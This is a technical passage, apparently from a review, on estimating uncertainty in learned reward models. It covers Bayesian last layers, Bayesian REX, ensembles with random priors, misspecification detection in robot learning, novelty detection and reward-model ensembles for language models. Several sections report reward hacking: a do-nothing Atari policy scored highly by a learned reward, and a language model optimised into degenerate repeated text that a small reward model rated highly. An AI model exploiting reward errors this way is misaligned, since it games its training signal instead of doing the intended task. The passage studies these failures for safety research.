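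Hein and colleagues studied classifiers, which use the same exponential formula to turn outputs into probabilities. They showed that as an input moves away from the training data in almost every direction, the probability of some class tends to 1. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to make classifiers less confident, only means the input has to move farther before this happens. Networks whose units respond only near training points instead give the classes almost equal probabilities far from the data, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior.

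The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. For images, Hein and colleagues therefore trained the network to be unconfident on random noise. With noise alone, the network stayed confident on slightly altered versions of the noise images, so during training they also searched for the alteration of each image that made the network most confident. The designer has to supply examples of unfamiliar inputs, as with the auxiliary states that Bajgar and colleagues recommend.

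### A distribution over the last layer

The final layer of a reward network is usually a linear model. The earlier layers turn a state into a list of learned features $\phi$, and the last layer computes $w \cdot \phi$. A designer can freeze the earlier layers and put a normal distribution over $w$ alone, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The probability that people prefer the state to a reference with a known reward of 0 is then approximately

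$$P \approx \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu \cdot \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}\right), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The numerator is the predicted reward, and its variance appears under the square root. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that the variance term keeps the probability away from 1 however far the input moves from the data. A distribution over the last layer's weights is enough, although they had expected to need one over every weight in the network. Designers can add this distribution to a trained network with a Laplace approximation, without retraining.

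The limit can still be extremely close to 1. Take a single feature whose weight is 0.99 ± 0.10, as after the 100 dirt scores in the terrain example. When the feature has the value $\alpha$, the mean reward is $0.99\alpha$ and the standard deviation is $0.10\alpha$. Both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so for large $\alpha$ it cancels and the probability approaches

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{0.99}{0.10\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(15.8) \approx 0.99999986$$

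The formula is an approximation, and here it underestimates the limiting confidence. The exact limit is the probability that the weight is positive, which is about $1 - 2 \times 10^{-23}$.

The formula's limit rises as more scores narrow the weight's spread. After a single score of 1, the weight is 0.50 ± 0.71 and the limit is 0.76. After ten such scores the limit is 0.992, and after a hundred it is the figure above. These scores all come from states where the feature equals 1, yet they raise confidence about states where it equals a million. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but only up to a point, and that it also lowers confidence near the data. With 100 scores, a wider prior would make almost no difference here, because the scores rather than the prior determine the weight's spread.

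In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the problem to the finite number of ReLU features, which makes the variance grow only as the square of the distance. They therefore add ReLUs with thresholds further and further out, each with a small random weight of mean 0. As an input moves away, it passes more thresholds, and each one adds some uncertainty. In the limit of infinitely many added ReLUs, their sum is a Gaussian process whose variance grows as the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and the preference probability approaches one half.

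The next table gives the probability that people prefer the reference, first with the weight fixed at 0.99, then with the distribution over the weight, and then with an added variance of $0.001\alpha^3$.

| Feature value, $\alpha$ | Fixed weight | Normal distribution over the weight | With the infinite-feature extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
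| 100 | $10^{-43}$ | 0.0000002 | 0.0085 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-4300}$ | 0.0000001 | 0.38 |

The extension works as intended at a distance of 10,000, but at 100 the model's confidence is still above 99%. A designer can choose a larger added variance, but the kernel has to stay negligible around the training data. The extension measures distance from the origin and assumes the data lie near it, so the designer has to centre and scale the inputs first. To improve the estimates at moderate distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the kernel to the network's internal representations.

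Neither method changes the predicted reward. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a classifier keeps its accuracy. But the mean at $\alpha = 10{,}000$ remains 9,900, so a planner that maximises expected reward will still head for that state. A distribution over the last layer also cannot help if the frozen layers give lava the same features as dirt.

### Learned features with a posterior on top

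The best-known application of this design to reward learning is Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) introduced it, and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. Bayesian REX learns to play Atari video games from 12 mediocre demonstrations ranked by their hidden game scores.

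The first stage trains a network that compresses the screen into 64 features. Training on the ranking alone does little to preserve information that didn't affect the order of those 12 demonstrations. Brown and Niekum suspected that this kind of overfitting had spoiled their results in some games. The 2020 version therefore also trains the features on tasks that need no ranking: predicting the player's action, predicting the next screen, estimating the time between two screens and reconstructing the image. These tasks partly counteract feature collapse, though all the training screens still come from the demonstrations.

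The second stage freezes the features and samples the weights of the last layer from their posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The likelihood is Bradley–Terry, applied to total returns. Since the reward is linear in the features, the return of a whole episode is

$$w \cdot \Phi, \qquad \Phi = \sum_{t} \phi(s_t)$$

and the program has to compute $\Phi$ only once per demonstration. It draws 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours of training for one. Policies trained on the posterior's average reward beat the best demonstration in all five games.

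The posterior also gives a range of returns for any policy. Brown and Niekum reported the mean and the 5% tail, which is the value below which the return falls for 5% of the sampled reward functions. They had noticed that policies with higher true scores also tended to play longer episodes. If the learned reward gave a small bonus for every frame, a long episode could have a high predicted return whatever happened in it, so they tested a policy that does nothing. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, this policy never releases the ball, and the game runs until the emulator stops after nearly 100,000 frames. Its true score is 0, but its mean predicted return was 6,256, compared with 21.5 for a partly trained policy with a true score of 44. The do-nothing policy's 5% tail was −135, the lowest of all the policies tested, so checking the tail would have exposed the problem.

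The reason is again proportional growth. While the ball stays put, almost every frame looks alike, so $\Phi$ is roughly the features of one frame multiplied by the length of the episode, and the mean and spread both scale with that length. The tail is negative only if more than 5% of the sampled reward functions give an idle frame a negative reward. A longer episode magnifies the tail but doesn't change that share.

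In Seaquest, a submarine game, the test failed. The do-nothing policy again scored 0 in the game, but Brown and colleagues found that its predicted return had a mean of 2,472 and a 5% tail of 843. The best of the partly trained policies had a tail of about 25. At least 95% of the posterior assigned a high return to doing nothing, so even a cautious choice based on the 5% tail would have favored that policy. Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered its tail to −578.

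The 2020 results for Breakout show a different weakness. The middle columns of the table show results from the original 12 demonstrations. For the last column, Brown and colleagues added a run of the do-nothing policy, ranked below the others, and a run of the best policy, ranked above them.

| Policy in Breakout | True score | Mean | 5% tail | 5% tail after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
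| Barely trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The policy that is by far the best looks the riskiest. The best demonstration scored only 32, so no demonstration reached the top layers of bricks, and the rankings left open the possibility that breaking those bricks was bad. The posterior's wide spread for this policy was appropriate, because a wide spread means that a policy is unfamiliar, not that it is harmful. But a system that chose the policy with the highest lower tail would have earned only a tenth of the achievable score, and between the last two policies it would have chosen the one that does nothing. Asking for two more rankings solved the problem.

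### Reading doubt from disagreement

The other approach trains an ensemble. The members share an architecture and train on the same data, but each starts from different random weights and usually receives the examples in a different order. Where the data determine the answer, the members should agree. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, and a designer can treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Since every layer varies between members, the ensemble doesn't depend on one frozen set of features.

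*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) makes perhaps the clearest case for ensembles of reward models. Its system receives an image of a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten actions each name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the system is given pictures of clothing or letters, for which it has no reward data. Nobody labels the eleventh action as safe, so the system has to work out when to choose it.

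The experiment used 2,000 trained reward networks, combined by a rule called *k-of-N*. The program draws $N$ networks at random, evaluates its current policy under each, and improves the policy against the $k$ networks under which it does worst. It repeats this 100 times with fresh draws. With $k = N$ the rule optimises the average reward, and with $k = 1$ and a large $N$ it approaches optimising for the worst case. The most cautious setting was 1-of-20, which required 2,000 networks for 100 draws of 20.

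A simplified calculation shows how strict it is to use the worst of 20 draws. Suppose the system can either make a particular guess or ask for help, which has a certain reward of 0.25. A share $q$ of the networks give the guess a reward of 1, and the rest give it 0. The worst of 20 draws is 1 only if all 20 networks drawn give it 1, which has a probability of about $q^{20}$. The guess therefore beats asking for help only if $q$ is above 93%, compared with 25% if the system used the average reward.

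When the program computed a policy for each image separately, 1-of-20 asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. The letters it didn't ask about tended to resemble digits, such as o, s or l. A policy based on a single network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. Caution had little effect on familiar inputs. On new digits, 1-of-20 asked for help only 2% of the time, and all the policies chose the right digit in 96% to 99% of cases.

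These figures depend on treating each image as its own decision problem. When the program computed one policy for the whole collection, the rates fell to 29% for clothing and 6% for letters. In that version, the worst network is the one with the lowest total predicted reward over thousands of images. A network that predicts a low reward for a guess on one image often predicts a high reward on another, so the totals differ much less than the individual predictions. A system that plans for many novel states at once can therefore look robust overall while guessing confidently in most of them.

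Two further tests strengthen the result. In the first, no action was always safe. Naming the digit $a$ earned $a + 1$ if correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if not, so blind guessing averaged −0.1 for every action, but the high digits carried larger gains and losses. The cautious policies moved towards the low digits on unfamiliar images. In the second, a simulated car had met obstacles only in the ditch beside the road, and then met them on the road. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some reward networks had extended the penalty from the ditch to the road. The single-network policies almost always drove at full speed.

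All of these systems observed their rewards directly in training rather than inferring them from what people said or did. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also assumed that the system has an accurate model of how its actions change the world, and their implementation stores a separate policy entry for every state. They describe it as a proof of concept.

### When every member agrees

The experiment works because the networks' predictions agree for one action and differ for the others. But the training data contain no evidence about the value of asking for help with a picture of a boot. The networks all predict 0.25 because the reward for asking was constant in training, and training with a preference for small weights then produces the same output for every input. If asking for help with a boot were harmful, all 2,000 networks would be wrong, and the cautious policy would ask even more often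 than the other policies. Mohammedalamen and colleagues could avoid this in a variant where help was sometimes unavailable, because the training data included a signal for whether it was available.

The networks also have to learn this agreement. Another variant added noise to the rewards and trained on 1% of the digits. As a result, the networks no longer consistently predicted a reward of 0.25 for help, and the robust policies stopped being cautious.

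Ensemble members share data, architecture and training method, so they can also share mistakes. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) found that when networks were too small to fit the target, an ensemble's spread did not reflect the errors, even within the training distribution. This is the neural version of concentration under misspecification, in which every member learns much the same wrong function.

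*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) identifies the lack of a prior in an ordinary ensemble as another cause. If every reward in the data is zero, all the members may learn to predict zero for all states, including those they have never seen. The same happens in the terrain example if each member of a linear ensemble has the features grass, dirt and lava and is trained to fit the scores with a small penalty on large weights. No score depends on the lava weight, so the penalty pushes it to 0 in every member. The ensemble then predicts 0 ± 0 for lava, where the exact posterior gives 0 ± 1.

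Their remedy is to give each member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum

$$f_k(x) + p_k(x)$$

and training adjusts only $f_k$ to make this sum fit the data. On familiar states, $f_k$ learns to cancel whatever $p_k$ contributes, so the members agree. For lava in the linear example, the penalty still pushes the trainable weight to 0, but each member keeps its own random lava weight from $p_k$. If those weights have a standard deviation of 1, so does the ensemble's prediction. Osband and colleagues prove that in the linear case with normal noise this is exact. If each member also fits its own noisy copy of the scores and the penalty matches the prior, every member is a sample from the true posterior.

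Another advantage of the fixed random network $p_k$ is that training can't make it discard features. A sensor that made no difference in the training data still affects $p_k$, so a new reading from it can make the members disagree. However, the trained network $f_k$ has learned to cancel $p_k$ on the data and may continue to cancel it elsewhere, so how much disagreement remains depends on how both networks extrapolate.

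Osband and colleagues also criticise dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less compute because it switches off random parts of one network. They prove that the spread of its predictions is the same whether the network is trained on one copy of a dataset or a thousand, so the spread can't reflect the amount of evidence. Brown and colleagues compared dropout and an ensemble of five ordinary networks with Bayesian REX. Dropout gave the do-nothing policy in Breakout a mean of 6,051 and a 5% tail of 3,912, so it ranked the worst policy best with high confidence. The ensemble correctly put that policy far below all the others, but it also put a policy that scored 389 well below one that scored 2, even by mean prediction. Five networks may be too few, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues used 2,000 on a much easier problem.

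### Later work on priors and penalties

Researchers soon used randomised priors outside the original exploration tasks. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) applied them to simulated driving, where a car switched to a backup policy whenever the ensemble's variance exceeded a threshold. According to *Scalable Bayesian optimization with high-dimensional outputs using randomized prior networks* (2023), later theory showed that the method's uncertainty estimates are conservative and reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

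More recent experiments qualify this. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to data in separate clusters. Uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between the clusters, both for a ten-member ensemble and for an ensemble with random ReLU networks as priors. They found that those prior networks were nearly linear over the whole range. Straight lines that match the data on both sides of a gap also agree with each other inside it, just as the linear reward model was most certain about a mixture of grass and dirt. An uncertainty estimate that is conservative relative to such a prior can therefore still be far too narrow.

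Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the ReLU priors with random sums of cosines that approximate a Gaussian process. The uncertainty then grew with distance from the data, including in the gaps. But the designer has to set a length scale, as with the Gaussian-process models that the ensemble was meant to replace. The authors recommend this kernel only where ordinary distance between inputs is a meaningful measure of similarity.

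Other recent work changes how a system uses or measures the disagreement. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an ensemble of noisy judges. Treating the judges as a distribution over reward functions was more robust to the noise than taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a second network that predicts the reward model's internal features, and uses the prediction error to penalize unfamiliar responses. An unfamiliar response may therefore receive little penalty if the reward model gives it features similar to those of familiar responses.

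## The view that a reward model cannot detect what it leaves out

However a reward model estimates its uncertainty, it can use only the features it receives. Let $\phi(s)$ be the features of a state, and let every reward function in the hypothesis space have the form $r(s) = g(\phi(s))$ for some function $g$. If two states $s$ and $s'$ have the same features, then for every $g$

$$r(s') = g(\phi(s')) = g(\phi(s)) = r(s)$$

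Any probability distribution over $g$ therefore makes the two rewards equal with probability 1, so the predicted reward is equally uncertain at both states. A rule based only on this distribution and the features, such as asking for help when the spread of predicted rewards is large, has to treat the two states alike. The proof doesn't require $g$ to be linear, so it also covers Gaussian processes and ensembles.

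Sometimes the camera records the difference between $s$ and $s'$ but the reward features omit it, so a program that examines the raw image could still flag it. In other cases, such as lava under a layer of dust, no sensor records the difference, and only people's behaviour can reveal it.

Some researchers conclude that any warning that the reward model has left something out must come from outside the posterior. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) object that methods which track uncertainty over the reward estimate which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is.

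### When a person looks irrational under every reward

In their example, a robot arm carries a cup too close to a woman, and she pushes it away. The robot's model has no feature for distance to people. Her push also lowers the arm, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup nearer the table. But if she had wanted that, she would have pushed straight down. Her push is an inefficient way to achieve anything the model can represent, which suggests that the model lacks a feature.

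The rationality coefficient $\beta$ can measure this. Designers usually fix it in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer it together with the weights $\theta$. They work with costs, so lower is better, and the probability of a demonstrated path $x$ with total features $\Phi(x)$ is

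$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta \cdot \Phi(x)}}{\int e^{-\beta\,\theta \cdot \Phi(\bar x)}\, d\bar x}$$

Doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would change nothing, so they restrict $\theta$ to length 1. Bayes' theorem then gives a joint posterior $b(\theta, \beta)$, and the robot can raise a flag when

$$\arg\max_\beta\, b(\beta \mid \theta) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

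When $\beta = 0$, all paths are equally probable whatever $\theta$ is, so a demonstration that fits only a very low $\beta$ barely changes the posterior over $\theta$. The method can avoid concentrating on the least wrong reward because its hypothesis space includes the possibility that the person's behaviour is unrelated to any reward in the model.

Suppose the robot's only feature is route length, which is 1 for the short route and 2 for the long one. The person may prefer short routes ($\theta = 1$) or long ones ($\theta = -1$). She is actually avoiding a hazard that the robot can't detect, which blocks the short route on half of her trips. After five trips by each route, the data are 77 times as probable under $\beta = 0$ as under $\beta = 2$, whichever sign $\theta$ has, and the robot raises the flag. If the hazard instead blocks the short route on every trip, she takes the long one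 on all ten. A preference for long routes with a high $\beta$ then fits the data perfectly, so the robot confidently infers the wrong preference.

Joint inference is too slow for a robot that has to respond while it moves. For physical corrections, the 2018 version therefore compares the person's push $u_H$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

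$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of joints. On a seven-jointed arm, a push of strength 5 where 3 would have been enough gives $\hat\beta = 0.22$, and a push of strength 3.1 gives 5.7. To find out which values indicate a missing feature, the researchers told people which aspect of the motion to correct and recorded their pushes. The robot then updates its weights by

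$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, q\, \big(\Phi(x_H) - \Phi(x_R)\big)$$

where $x_R$ is the planned path, $x_H$ is the path after the push, $\alpha$ is a step size and $q$ is the estimated probability that some reward in the model explains the push. An ordinary learner sets $q = 1$. At $q = 0$ the robot learns nothing from the push.

In the demonstration experiments, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. The model had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high $\beta$ on the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, $\beta$ was low for all weights. But from another starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then made the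 long-route mistake, confidently inferring that such a path was meant to avoid the laptop.

The method also made the opposite mistake. The feature for height above the table rewarded lowering the cup to the tabletop immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the model had the right feature. With all twelve demonstrations, the method identified the correct weights.

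In a separate user study, twelve people corrected the arm while it was learning. Bobu and colleagues found that when the relevant feature was missing, estimating $q$ brought the robot significantly closer to the intended behaviour than learning from every push. When the feature was present, they detected no difference. Participants reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense because ignoring a push stops the robot from learning something wrong from it but doesn't supply the missing feature.

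Judging pushes one at a time may also cause false alarms, because a push that looks wasteful on its own may be a sensible first step. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) point out that people often need several corrections, which earlier methods treat as independent events. They found that people conveyed their objectives best when the robot reasoned over the whole sequence.

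The bigger limitation is that the model fits poorly only if the data include behavior it can't explain. That behavior could be detours around a hazard, so people don't have to enter it. But if no training map contained lava, the scores for grass and dirt are the same whether lava's reward is 10 or −10, and so is every measure of fit computed from them. The first warning can come only when the robot approaches lava and somebody pushes it away. A warning that late may be good enough for a cup near a laptop, but not where the first mistake is irreversible.

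*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the model has the right feature but people taught it badly. The paper gives each feature its own $\beta_i$. When $\beta_i$ is near 0, the demonstrations fit every weight on feature $i$ equally well. The robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations, compares this with simulations, and asks about features that vary as if nobody had attended to them. In simulation, this recovered the reward better than asking about random features. The user study didn't test the detection step, because the robot always named the right feature.

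A feature that never varied is a problem for this method. If a robot has a lava sensor but lava appears in no demonstration, the sensor reads zero every time, and low variance normally counts as a sign of careful attention. Merker and colleagues also assume that the designer can supply a list of candidate features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should resolve features that the teaching left unclear, makes the same assumption. In one experiment, Merker and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant features from the list. They instructed it to reject any feature whose effect on behaviour was unclear, so the robot would never ask about those features.

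### Novelty detectors that ignore the reward

A novelty detector can raise an alarm before any person reacts. It models the training inputs and flags inputs that look different, without using the reward model. One version fits a probability density $p(x)$ to raw inputs such as camera images and flags those whose density falls below a threshold, perhaps chosen so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. Another trains a network to compress and rebuild the training inputs, then flags inputs that it rebuilds badly. Either version can use pixels that the reward features discard, so it could flag a field of red lava that the terrain classifier labels as dirt.

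In practice, density models have often failed at this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs that fail to flag pictures of house numbers. They also show that a perfect density model wouldn't solve the problem, because density depends on how the designer encodes the input. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible re-encoding of a single number, then

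$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert f'(x) \rvert}$$

Suppose brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1 with density $2x$. A dim input at 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and a bright one at 0.9 has 1.8, so the dim one looks unusual. If the camera stores $x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere and nothing looks unusual. If it stores $x^4$, the dim input has a density of 50 and the bright one 0.62, so the bright one looks unusual. All three encodings contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that designers need to build in explicit prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly, but a designer who forgot about lava would find that hard to do.

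Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the probability of an input being from elsewhere depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{elsewhere})/p(x)$, but a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. Given one input of each kind, choosing the one with the lower density under the exact familiar distribution identifies the unfamiliar input 86% of the time. Choosing the larger number is right 92% of the time, but that requires knowing that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

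Designers can train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but the examples have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs it later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of things that were neither. The network then recognised bottles and cans as neither, but did badly on hamsters and mice.

A detector that ignores the reward also can't distinguish changes that matter to people from changes that don't. Suppose a network is given a 10,000-pixel image of a lawn and reconstructs the lawn as it looked in training. Evening light that shifts every pixel by 0.1 produces a total squared error of 100, while broken glass that changes 25 pixels by 0.5 produces an error of 6.25. Any threshold low enough to detect the glass would also be exceeded by the evening light, so the robot would stop every evening.

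Many detectors use the features of a trained network instead of raw inputs, so the identical-features argument applies to them too. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training data in the network's feature space. The detector scored 0.537, where random guessing scores 0.5, because training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats.

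*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a detector of this kind to language models. The detector compares responses written before and after training against the reward model, using the reward model's own compressed feature space. It measures reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward, by the share of later responses that are statistical outliers. This can reveal drift that does not show up in the reward scores. But if the reward model compresses a good response and a bad one to the same point, the detector cannot distinguish them.

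### When two sources of evidence disagree

Conflict between two sources of reward evidence can also reveal an error that neither source's own posterior shows. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose Alice says she wants toast but eats cake, don't try to work out which source is wrong. They start from two reward functions, one per source, and look for a distribution that covers the plausible errors in both. They want it to have four properties:

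- It includes every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, since each source may have only a few wrong weights.
- It includes intermediate trade-offs. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest, and the options are 9 hours for 1 dollar, 5 hours for 2, 2 hours for 6 and 1 hour for 9. The distribution should then include rewards that favour the middle two flights as well.
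- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the rewards in the distribution lead to it too.
- The rewards in the distribution lead to each source's behaviour about equally often.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates a set of trajectories, with a random share from an agent that optimises the first reward and the rest from an agent that optimises the second. It then finds a single reward that explains the mixed set as if one person had produced it, and repeats this with other shares to build a distribution of rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals. MIRD has the last two properties but not the first two. A variant called MIRD-IF, which draws trajectories from all the feature-by-feature mixtures of the two rewards, has the first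 two and the balance between behaviours, but only a weak form of the third.

A simulated kitchen shows why no method can fully satisfy all the listed properties. One source gives cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. Cake and toast both start with dough, which uses up the flour that pasta needs. Neither source would lead the robot to make pasta, so by the third property it should make dough. But pasta has the highest reward in a mixture that takes cake's 0 from one source and toast's 0 from the other, so by the first property a robot designed to keep its options open should leave the flour alone. In the experiments, each method's behaviour followed from which of these properties it had. They used only this small kitchen, where the program could compute every value exactly.

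If both sources omit the same thing, there is no conflict to detect. An engineer who forgets lava when she writes a reward may also give all her demonstrations on maps without lava. If both sources then give lava a weight of zero, every mixture of them does too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the more a method trusts the behaviour on which the sources agree, the less it protects against errors they share.

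### The reply that the model needs better features

Defenders of faithful inference can reply that the proof holds only for a fixed set of features. Once a feature separates $s$ from $s'$, uncertainty about its weight can make the posterior uncertain about one state but not the other. This happened in the terrain example when lava had its own feature, and probably also in Lavaland with the 50 raw measurements. If a novelty detector can distinguish lava from dirt in an image, a reward model could use the same image. The reward model could also learn from people's feedback that evening light doesn't matter, which a separate detector can't do. This is a good reply for differences that the sensors record.

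Progress on better features has been slow, however. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, using only the features of a pretrained network. On a hard pair of datasets, more than 5% error remained even with the largest network, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data. They treat this error as the minimum for any detector that uses those features, although their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might do better. Features that separate familiar from unfamiliar states aren't enough either, because the posterior can still concentrate. When they applied a Laplace approximation to a network's last layer, the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew.

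Richer models also make a poor fit harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive hypothesis space is more likely to contain some reward that explains a given input fairly well, and the unexplained part then looks like noise. The robot needs much more human input before it can tell that no reward in the space fits all of it. Computation is another obstacle. Merker and colleagues search over subsets of features, and they shorten the list of features first partly because eight features have 256 subsets and thirty have more than a billion.

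The reply doesn't help with lava under dust. If the camera image is the same as for dirt, every feature computed from it is the same too, so a novelty detector that uses the same camera can't distinguish the two. The robot needs a different sensor, such as one for heat, or a person who knows where the lava is.

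## Tests of uncertainty estimates in language reward models

Most reward models in practical use score text, so a novel state for them is a response unlike those people compared in the training data. If faithful inference or a diverse ensemble is enough, estimated uncertainty should be high wherever the reward model is badly wrong. But some of the model's worst errors should come with low uncertainty if it can't detect what it leaves out.

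### How optimisation finds unfamiliar responses

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the program changes the language model itself, usually to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the language model being trained and $\pi_0$ the same model before this training. The second term penalises distance from $\pi_0$, so a small $\lambda$ lets the responses change more.

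Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 64 responses then has an average error of about 1.7. Now suppose 32 of the 64 are of an unfamiliar kind, no better or worse on average, but with errors that have a standard deviation of 3. The top response then comes from the unfamiliar half about 99% of the time, and about nine tenths of its score is error.

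*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes an extreme case of a reward model overrating a response. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, a language model that had been trained for a long time against a small reward model produced a paragraph that ended in repetitions of "ensure quality and quality". The small reward model gave this response 7.1, while a larger one that stood in for the true reward gave it −0.9.

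### Ensembles that start from one pretrained model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large body of text. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a reward, then fine-tune it on people's comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble built this way is more uncertain where its predictions are less accurate. Every member started as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random last layer, and trained on a random half of the comparisons, each counted twice. The data were human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and the models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

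In their first experiment, the program chose which comparisons to learn from. It repeatedly drew 16 at random and revealed people's answer to the one that looked most informative, up to a total of 4,096. Choosing the comparison on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random, and neither were two other selection rules.

That result could occur even with good uncertainty estimates if all the comparisons were about equally informative, since no selection rule would then help. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the estimates directly. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on answers sampled from those probabilities. They could then compare the exact error of each prediction with the disagreement among the ensemble members. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 members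 and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

A correlation of 0.36 is weak. If disagreement and error are roughly jointly normal, then of two comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The ensemble's averaged predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people preferred it about 70% of the time. Much of the uncertainty in this task is aleatoric, so a model's probabilities can be right on average even if the model can't identify which of them rest on little evidence.

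Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They also thought that thousands of members might be enough, based on how the correlation grew with ensemble size. Their experiments covered one task with fairly small models. The summaries came from a fixed collection, and none were written by a language model optimised against the ensemble under test.

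### Five pretraining runs and twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suspicion about pretraining. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for each task. They repeated this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

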